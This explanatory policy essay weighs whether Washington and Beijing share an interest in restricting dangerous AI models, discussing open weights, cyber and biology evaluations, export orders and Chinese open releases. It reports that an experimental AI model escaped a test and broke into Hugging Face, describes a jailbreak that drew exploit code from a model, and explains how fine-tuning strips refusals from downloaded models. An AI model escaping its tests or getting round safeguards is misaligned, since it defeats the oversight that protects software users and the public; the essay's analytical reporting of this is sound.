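# Do China and the United States Share an Interest in Restricting Dangerous AI Models?

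## The claim that Beijing and Washington want the same limits

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models but distribute them differently. The leading American developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Both governments treat AI as a contest for economic and military advantage.

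Some analysts and officials hold that the two governments share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from criminals, terrorists and others likely to do serious harm with them. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Other analysts doubt that Beijing wants this badly enough to give up what it gains from publishing models.

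### Weights, open models and closed models

During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until a model can produce useful text or code. Those numbers are the model's weights, and much of what the model has learned sits in them, as Scientific American explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Whoever holds the weights, and enough hardware, can run the model and alter it. Users of a closed model never hold them. They send requests to the developer's service, where the developer can monitor the requests, refuse them or cut a user off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. (People often call these models "open source", which strictly means something more.)

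A developer cannot take back an open release. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the developer can delete the files from its own page, but copies remain on other people's machines, and once users have modified and shared them, neither the developer nor a regulator can trace them. Suppose a company learns three months after launch that its model will write working malware for anyone who phrases the request a certain way. The company can block such requests for every user at once if the model is closed, but if it is open, the company can only publish a safer version, and people who want malware will keep the old one.

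Safeguards on a downloaded model are weak because the user can remove them. A commercial service usually screens requests and answers with separate programs (classifiers), which a person running a private copy can leave out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, but someone who holds the weights can train it a little further, on examples in which it complies, until the refusals fade. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls this ability to remove safeguards a central difference between open and closed models, and MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem. A developer can do somewhat better by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, since the user then has to supply the missing knowledge.

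Hardware still limits who can run the largest open models. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast discussion from July 2026, estimated that running one of the largest Chinese models requires about a dozen specialised processors and a couple of million dollars. Most individuals could not afford that, but a well-funded criminal group or any state could.

### The argument for a shared interest

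Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper made the case in its strongest form in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, published in the magazine The Wire China in June 2026. Their argument rests on the fact that open weights cross borders whatever governments do, not on goodwill. China blocks Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing open models, yet models from Chinese companies account for 41 percent of the downloads there. Researchers have also shown that people with modest computing budgets can improve open models and adapt them for harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. An open model from either country can therefore harm people in both.

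Loke and Casper add an argument that many versions of the claim lack. Both governments favor open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation, and Beijing has built them into its industrial strategy. A disaster traced to an open model would probably provoke a public backlash in both countries, which would damage the open ecosystem that both governments want to keep. On this view, oversight protects openness, and Loke and Casper do not ask for a ban. They also argue that open models are unusually easy for distrustful states to check, because researchers anywhere can inspect published weights and test them against a standard.

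This last point is weaker than it looks, because outsiders can inspect weights only after a developer has published them, and by then nobody can recall them. Inspection would be useful for finding out whether a rival had broken an agreed standard, but it would not prevent a harmful release.

Others reach a similar conclusion with shorter arguments. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whichever country built it, and that neither government can contain extreme misuse alone. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it is too dangerous for either side to race ahead without engaging the other on grave risks. Sheehan (2026) asks for less in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States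 and China*. He expects each government to reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now.

Werbach (2025) identifies a limit to all these arguments in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Many dangerous uses of AI, such as attacks through software flaws that nobody has patched, have military or intelligence value, and neither government is likely to give up the ability to carry them out. Any shared interest is in denying these capabilities to third parties.

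### What China gains from openness, and what it stands to lose

The opposing view grants that open models carry risk and holds that China comes out ahead anyway. Open release has put Chinese technology into the daily work of programmers around the world, which brings goodwill, customers for Chinese cloud services, and investors and talent for young companies. It also presses on the prices that American developers can charge. Webster (2026), who lists these benefits in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that Beijing could stop such releases if it wished and so far has not. Cheung and Wang describe a security benefit as well: with the weights in hand, Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports Sheehan's judgement that openness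 has too many political advantages for the Communist Party to drop. (That is consistent with his hopes for safety work, since a government can test models and still let companies publish them.)

Even Loke and Casper concede part of this, writing that Chinese policymakers welcome open models as a way to weaken the effect of American controls on chip exports.

The other half of the argument is that China may have little to lose from open models. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for national security, because most people lack the computing power to use the largest models at a threatening scale, and the one actor that has it, the United States, already has stronger models. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk made a similar point about cyberattacks. The Chinese state has collected unpatched software flaws for years, so it already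 lives with many of them, and it believes it has domestic insurgencies under control. Webster thinks officials may also be reassured that Chinese models are behind. If the leading Chinese open models trail the American frontier by about six months, as is commonly estimated in Silicon Valley, American companies will probably encounter any new danger first, and Beijing will have time to block the next release.

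The engineer's argument omits criminal organisations with a few million dollars, which fall between the ordinary user and the US government. In the same ChinaTalk discussion, Irene Zhang named the scam operations in Myanmar that want Chinese citizens' personal data, and added that Chinese government systems get hacked all the time. Webster raises the damage to China's reputation if the world blames a Chinese model for a catastrophe, and compares it with the recriminations over Covid. China is therefore exposed to real risks, but it is much harder to say how large Beijing believes they are.

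### What makes a model dangerous

In this dispute, a dangerous model is one that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, chiefly by cyberattack or with biological or chemical weapons. Whether a model is dangerous depends on its added risk, meaning how much its release would raise the chance of serious harm given everything already available. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find in a minute adds no risk.

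The evidence is fairly direct for cyberattacks, because a model can do much of the work itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and that it would not release the model to the public. Webster cautions that a skilled security team with very large computing resources had worked with the model to find those flaws, so an attacker would need more than the weights. The same abilities help defenders. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports that Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

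Biological harm is a harder case because someone has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial to see how much language models help with that work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

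The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference well within chance. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to a bit more than a doubling. The group with the models also got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps, even though more of them did not finish.

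This result does not prove that the biological danger is small. So few participants in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested date from mid-2025. If Chinese open models trail the American frontier by six months, those released in August 2026 roughly match American models from February 2026, which are about half a year newer than the newest model in the trial. The participants were novices, so the result has little bearing on what a trained biologist could do with the same help. However, they had an advantage over a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. The models ran without safety classifiers, which makes the test somewhat closer to the use of a privately downloaded model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

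### A release test for one state

Webster expects Chinese officials to curb open releases only when the security risks that they cannot mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. A small formula makes that reasoning easier to follow. Let *B* be what a state gains when a company publishes a model's weights, over and above what it would gain from the same model as a closed service. Let *p* be the added risk, and let *L* be the loss that this state itself would suffer if the harm occurred. The state gains from release if

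*B* > *p* × *L*.

For illustration, if *B* is 10 and *p* is 5%, then *pL* equals *B* when *L* is 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. The state gains by withholding the model only if its own loss would exceed 200. With a loss of 150, the expected loss is 7.5 and the state gains by releasing the model, but with a loss of 300, the expected loss is 15 and it gains by withholding it.

Two states can agree completely about the science and about how bad an attack would be, and still reach opposite decisions about publishing the same model. If the model gives each state a 5% chance of losing 300, each faces an expected loss of 15. One state earns its AI revenue mainly from closed services and gains only 10 from publication, so it should withhold the model. The other uses open models to win foreign users and support its own chipmakers, and gains 20, so it should publish. The same split can appear if the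 gains are equal but the losses differ, for example because one state's banks and power stations are easier to attack.

China and the United States will want the same restriction only if the expected loss without it, *p* × *L*, exceeds the burden of adopting it, *B*, in both countries. Loke and Casper, Singer and Sullivan establish that *p* × *L* is above zero for both, but nobody has measured *p*, *L* or *B*. This is the main difficulty for the claim of a shared interest.

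The result is also very sensitive to *p*. With a benefit of 10, an added risk of 1% puts the break-even loss at 1,000, and an added risk of 10% puts it at 100. Evidence as uncertain as the biological trial could therefore leave two honest governments ten times apart on how much harm would justify a restriction. Mitigation matters for the same reason: if developers can cut the added risk from 5% to 1% by removing hazardous training data, a state that would have withheld the model may now prefer to publish it. (The added risk also falls if a rival is about to release something equally capable.)

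The formula is crude in two ways. *L* covers only the state's own losses, so it counts harm to foreigners only if that harm leads to blame or retaliation against the state. A government that reasons this way will publish more than is good for the world. But the formula also ignores that publishing a model is irreversible, while withholding it leaves the state free to publish later. A government unsure about *p* therefore has some reason to wait, even when the expected benefit slightly exceeds the expected loss.

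### Restrictions against misuse and restrictions against rivals

The restrictions discussed so far target misuse. They are meant to keep a capability from anyone likely to do serious harm with it, whatever their nationality. Restrictions against rivals are meant to keep a capability or technology from a competing state and its firms. A developer that blocks requests for help with pathogens from all its customers is restricting misuse, while American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China are largely aimed at a rival. Many measures serve both purposes. For example, a ban on sending model weights abroad would stop both foreign hackers and foreign competitors.

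A state can want to limit dangerous AI without wanting to hold back a rival's AI, or the reverse, and each side has reason to suspect the other of mixing the two aims. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if Washington used safety talks to press China to restrict its open models, Beijing would see this as a backdoor attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The state-run Global Times made a similar complaint in October 2026 in *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, which calls for cooperation on shared dangers and warns that one-sided limits on China could be presented in the language of arms control.

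Two governments can adopt similar rules without sharing a motive. In November 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think each leader already favoured that policy for his own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Sheehan's approach also relies on separate reasons being enough to produce similar rules.

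The two governments' separate reasons for restricting models can also lapse at different times, though. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, predict that Beijing will begin to restrict open releases around late 2028. They name three triggers, which are consolidation among Chinese developers, foreign users' dependence on Chinese systems, and models becoming a cheap commodity. All three concern competition rather than misuse. Jason Hsu, in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, likewise calls China's generosity temporary and urges the United States to fill the gap with open models of its own. If they are right, China could adopt a restriction that looks just like the one Loke and Casper's argument calls for, but that covers the most valuable models and leaves out a cheaper one that is more useful to a criminal.

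The details of a rule give some clue to its motive. A restriction triggered by a threshold for cyber or biological capability, and that also binds unvetted users at home, seems aimed at misuse. One that covers whatever models are most advanced and stops only foreigners seems aimed more at rivals. The strongest evidence for the shared-interest claim would be a case in which Beijing blocked a commercially attractive release, both at home and abroad, because the model could be dangerous if misused.

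### What the evidence can show

Speeches are the easiest evidence of Beijing's motives to find, and the easiest to over-read. A leader's speech gives officials a general direction but rarely settles what will happen to a particular model. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for "open source and openness", and many commentators took this as a promise that open models would continue. The Strategist traces the slogan back to 2017 and notes that Chinese officials and media have also applied it to data sets and chip designs. In the same speech, Xi called for measures against loss of control, so either side can quote him.

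Non-binding documents, such as voluntary risk frameworks and scholars' draft laws, are better evidence of what people in the Chinese policy world think the dangers are. They can describe a risk in terms an American specialist would recognise, but they cannot show that anyone will give anything up to reduce it. Cheung and Wang see growing support for sorting open models into tiers by risk, but they describe it as still a discussion among legal scholars and in Party media.

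Binding rules are stronger evidence of what a government wants than nonbinding statements, because they burden companies, and rules in force are stronger evidence than drafts. Practice can be stricter or looser than the text. Zhang said on ChinaTalk that, on paper, Chinese regulators do not test models for biological dangers before release, but she doubts they are unaware of what the models can do, since they are probably in close contact with the developers.

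Company conduct is hard to interpret because firms have their own motives. When Alibaba kept the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 model closed, Webster thought the most likely reason was commercial, and Alibaba later returned to publishing the weights of its top models. Official silence is also ambiguous. Webster infers from the steady open releases that Beijing did not regard them as unacceptable risks. That inference is reasonable if officials knew what the models could do, but another ChinaTalk contributor, Aqib Zakaria, doubts that regulators check for cyber or biological capabilities at all.

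Diplomacy allows follow-up questions, which the public record does not. Sheehan writes that the Americans cannot take Chinese officials at their word when they say they take a risk seriously and test for it. But over the course of a dialogue, it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the problem and worked on safeguards. He treats that as information about what a government might do, to be considered along with its interests, and does not claim that it guarantees action.

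## What the United States restricts, and from whom

No American rule bars a company from publishing a model's weights. Existing US limits apply to closed models, foreign users and chips, and private companies set some of the most important limits.

### Mythos and its chosen defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute tested this skill in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, starting with exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview completed the expert-level exercises 73% of the time, while no model could complete them before April 2025.

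A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It could not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. In May, the AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

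These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was monitoring them for intruders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the testers had already given it network access. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

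Other models also caught up quickly. In the May results, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had in April. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that sceptics cite such comparisons and the absence of a cyber catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch. A model's added risk depends on what people can already get, so Anthropic's restriction probably did the most good in its first weeks.

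Anthropic meant to use that time to give defenders a head start. Under the programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and a few other large partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The company had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of them without human steering. Webster's caution about the skilled team behind the work can still hold if the team built the set-up and the model did the searching. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared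 by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access by June.

This was mainly a restriction against misuse. Neither an American hobbyist nor a hacker in Shanghai could use Mythos Preview. But in the same announcement, Anthropic also wrote that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI.

Beijing probably sees the scheme differently. When the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw that Mythos found, Chinese users can install the repair along with everyone else. But a Chinese bank that wants to check its own private software needs access to the model. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access at a closed meeting in Singapore, and the company refused, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report. American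 officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Beijing may have wanted the model for defence, attack or both, and the reported exchange doesn't show which.

The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained Mythos (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic withdrew the access without needing a threat.

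### The June order

Anthropic released the next version on 9 June in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, came with filters that divert risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners only, was the same model with fewer safeguards.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a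 particular frontier model.

A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later repeated the exercise with other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method added almost nothing to what a Chinese user could already do with a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

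Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter itself. He warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions he relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach military intelligence users in listed countries.

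Both provisions fit the order badly. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The order also treated using a model over the internet as exporting it. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions that using cloud software this way was not an export, and a bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the department the power it now claimed.

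*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay in the Harvard Law Review, develops the objection by comparing the use of Fable with access to a program's code. Under the export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States the human-readable source code of a controlled program can count as an export, but giving them the compiled version does not, even though an engineer could, with enough work, reconstruct the source from it. Someone who uses Fable sees less than someone who has a compiled program, because the weights never leave the company's servers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

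The government lifted its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The group comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the order, and Fable 5 came back for users around the world the next day. In between, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

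The restriction is hard to attribute to a single motive. Its legal basis was foreign military intelligence and it applied only to foreigners, which suggests it was aimed at rivals. But a flaw in a safeguard triggered it, and the government lifted it after Anthropic fixed the flaw, as one would expect if the aim was to prevent misuse. Even then, Lutnick kept to the official rationale, explaining the withdrawal by the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post that Fox Business quotes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that a cyber danger frightened officials and they used the most readily available legal tool, which happened to be one for use against foreign states.

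### What the companies hold back now

The June order changed OpenAI's behaviour too. At the administration's request, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-5.6, first to government-approved partners. In September it set limits on GPT-6 Astra, which *Path to Astra* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserves the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

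Anthropic used to hand-pick who got access but now takes applications. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access since October, and life scientists can apply through a separate programme. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards on dangerous subjects.

All these arrangements depend on the developer keeping the weights.

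### The rule on weights that nobody enforced

The United States once had a standing control on model weights written into its export rules. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion rule, which combined new chip controls with a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models. The licence requirement applied to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), a figure that China's commerce ministry also used in its draft controls of October 2026. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (roughly, per weight) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP, or just over 10^26.

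The rule did not cover published weights, so a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in a restricted country but not to post them for anyone to download. This makes little sense as protection against misuse, but more sense as a way to stop rivals from buying or stealing an American company's secrets, since published weights are no longer secret. The declared aim was broad. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (Akin Gump, 2025) describes a framework for spreading the benefits of AI while protecting national security and foreign policy interests.

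A threshold in FLOP also measures the computation that went into a model, which is only a rough guide to the danger. For example, a later version of Mythos Preview did much better in the AI Security Institute's second round of tests, even though there had been no new release.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule and would not enforce it, but the text stayed in the regulations. Commerce formally rescinded it, including the category for model weights, in a chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight explain in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). People often date the rescission to the May 2025 announcement, as the Harvard Law Review essay does.

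### A review that leaves out open models

Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review rather than a licence requirement. Developers can let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before release, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials told American companies that the review would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. They also said they were considering whether to add open models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. The White House had not published its framework for testing models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

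Exempting open models seems backwards, because officials examine the models that a company can still correct or withdraw after launch and skip those that nobody can recall. The exemption is partly defensible because the strongest models are mostly closed, so reviewing closed models should reveal a new danger first. Moonshot would also be unlikely to volunteer its models to the American government. This defence weakens as open models catch up with closed ones.

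Competition with China probably explains more. An AFP report in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, gives it as the likely reason and quotes Trump saying he did not want restrictions under which "we come in second to China". Here rivalry is a reason for fewer restrictions, because Washington wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The Biden administration had also chosen not to restrict open models, for less combative reasons. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open weights for risks rather than restrict them immediately.

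The Straits Times reports that some officials considered going further by restricting open-weight models, and met objections from across the technology industry. Microsoft (2026) published a letter that month defending open models as a foundation of American AI leadership. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology. Another bill proposed that year, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal agencies from using models from China and other adversaries.

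Such bans would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers abroad could still download the same files and attackers in the United States would have no reason to obey. The bans are meant to address other worries, such as hidden flaws in Chinese software or American dependence on it.

### Chips and rented computing

American chip controls are openly aimed at China. The first set, in October 2022, was meant to slow Chinese military modernisation, and the government tightened it a year later to close gaps, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* recounts. By 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese companies anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could still train its models by renting time on someone else's chips in a country such as Malaysia.

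On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that route. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It can apply to chips a data centre already has if the operator starts renting them to such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Commerce issued the rule as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The department said it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

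The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. If each chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, 750 chips perform 3 × 10^17 a second and would take about ten and a half years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese company under the limit therefore could not train a frontier model in any useful time, but it could easily run one, since ChinaTalk estimated that the largest Chinese models need about a dozen processors to run.

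The rule therefore constrains a rival's laboratories but hardly affects criminals, who need far fewer chips and can use open models trained by others. Chip controls could still reduce misuse indirectly by delaying when a Chinese company publishes a really dangerous model. But they may also encourage publication, if Loke and Casper are right that Chinese policymakers value open models as a way to reduce the controls' effect. Enforcement is also uncertain. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

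### Distillation

A company short of chips can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The company doesn't get the rival's weights, but its model can acquire some of the rival model's abilities. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting Claude's capabilities this way.

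The dispute matters for the shared-interest claim because distillation blurs the line between using a model and obtaining it. If training on a closed model's answers can reproduce its abilities, then limiting who may query it protects the developer's commercial lead as well as the public. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the Commerce Department will cite distillation to justify treating access as an export. It argues that this probably would not work, for the same reason that compiled code does not count as source code.

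A Chinese developer could similarly argue that a customer who keeps a model's answers has taken nothing more than those answers. Even so, distillation could create a separate danger, because a developer might copy a closed model's skill at finding software flaws without the model's filters and publish the result.

### Which of these Beijing could share

The measures differ a good deal in whom they keep out.

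| Measure | Whom it keeps out | What it keeps from them | Stated purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vetting for Mythos | Anyone it has not vetted, American or foreign | Full cyber and biology capabilities | Help defenders, prevent misuse | In force, wider since October 2026 |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | Users outside a small group | Advanced cyber functions | Prevent misuse | Announced September 2026 |
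| June 2026 export order | All foreign nationals | Any use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Deny them to foreign military intelligence | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| AI Diffusion rule on weights | Foreign recipients without a licence | Weights of large closed models | National security and foreign policy | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
| Voluntary federal review | Nobody | Nothing, though it may delay a release | Find security risks early | Text unpublished in September 2026 |
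| Chip controls | Chinese companies and others in restricted countries | Advanced chips and large amounts of rented computing | Protect national security | In force, wider since November 2026 |
| Proposed bans on Chinese models | American users | Chinese AI products | Protect American systems | Bills from 2025 |

The chip controls and the proposed bans are meant to hold China back, so Beijing cannot share those policies. It might copy the form of the weights rule or the June order, but each state would then be guarding its own technology from the other.

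The vetting schemes are a better candidate. China has banks, power stations and government networks to protect, and it would gain if their defenders could use a powerful model before attackers could. Beijing could want this without giving up open models. A Chinese developer might give Chinese network operators access to a new model for a few weeks, let them fix the vulnerabilities it found, and then publish the weights. In the release test, *B* would be small because the developer would release the model later but keep most of the benefits of openness.

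The protection would also be limited, because many organisations are slow to install software fixes and would still be exposed on the day of publication. For biological weapons, a short delay would achieve very little, because a few weeks is too short to protect people against them. A model that could help someone make such weapons would have to stay closed or have the dangerous knowledge removed before release.

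China could also agree with the idea of testing models before release. But the US version is voluntary and exempts the open models that the argument for a common interest depends on. If American negotiators asked China to stop Moonshot from publishing a dangerous model, they would be asking for a rule that the United States has not made for Meta or Nvidia.

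## Kimi K3 and Beijing's support for open models

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American systems. The Chinese government allowed the release, which cannot have surprised officials, because Moonshot had announced it eleven days earlier.

### From announcement to download

Moonshot introduced the model on 16 July in a post titled *Kimi K3* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. The company conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but claimed it beat every other model it tested. At first people could use K3 only through Moonshot's products and paid service. The company promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

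The launch post describes K3's skill at coding, chip design and video editing in detail but reports no tests for misuse. It warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and advises customers to set firmer limits themselves.

Beijing's city government publicised Kimi K3 on 18 July in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July, along with a technical report (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

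Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, alter and resell K3, with a few conditions. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence's only rule on misuse is that users must obey the law. The conditions protect Moonshot's revenue and reputation, and a criminal would ignore them.

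Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). One of Nvidia's H200 processors has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs twelve just to load the model, which matches the ChinaTalk estimate of about a dozen. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for running K3 efficiently, but a criminal group that wanted one private copy could use fewer, and could rent them instead of buying them.

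### What Xi said about openness and security

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after Moonshot's announcement. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he first urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" so that AI could drive growth. He then called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and keep AI under human control.

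Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Xi encouraged open source without conditions. This is accurate for his sentence on open source but misleading about the speech as a whole. Xi did not explain how that sentence fits with the rest of the speech. Neither the English text nor the Chinese one, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), mentions model weights, and Xi named no capability that would make a model too dangerous to publish.

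Webster reads the speech as reflecting a tension that Beijing has not resolved. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and one of China's main regulations on generative AI commits the state to emphasizing both equally. The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", so an official who uses it may be thinking of hackers, unreliable software or political control.

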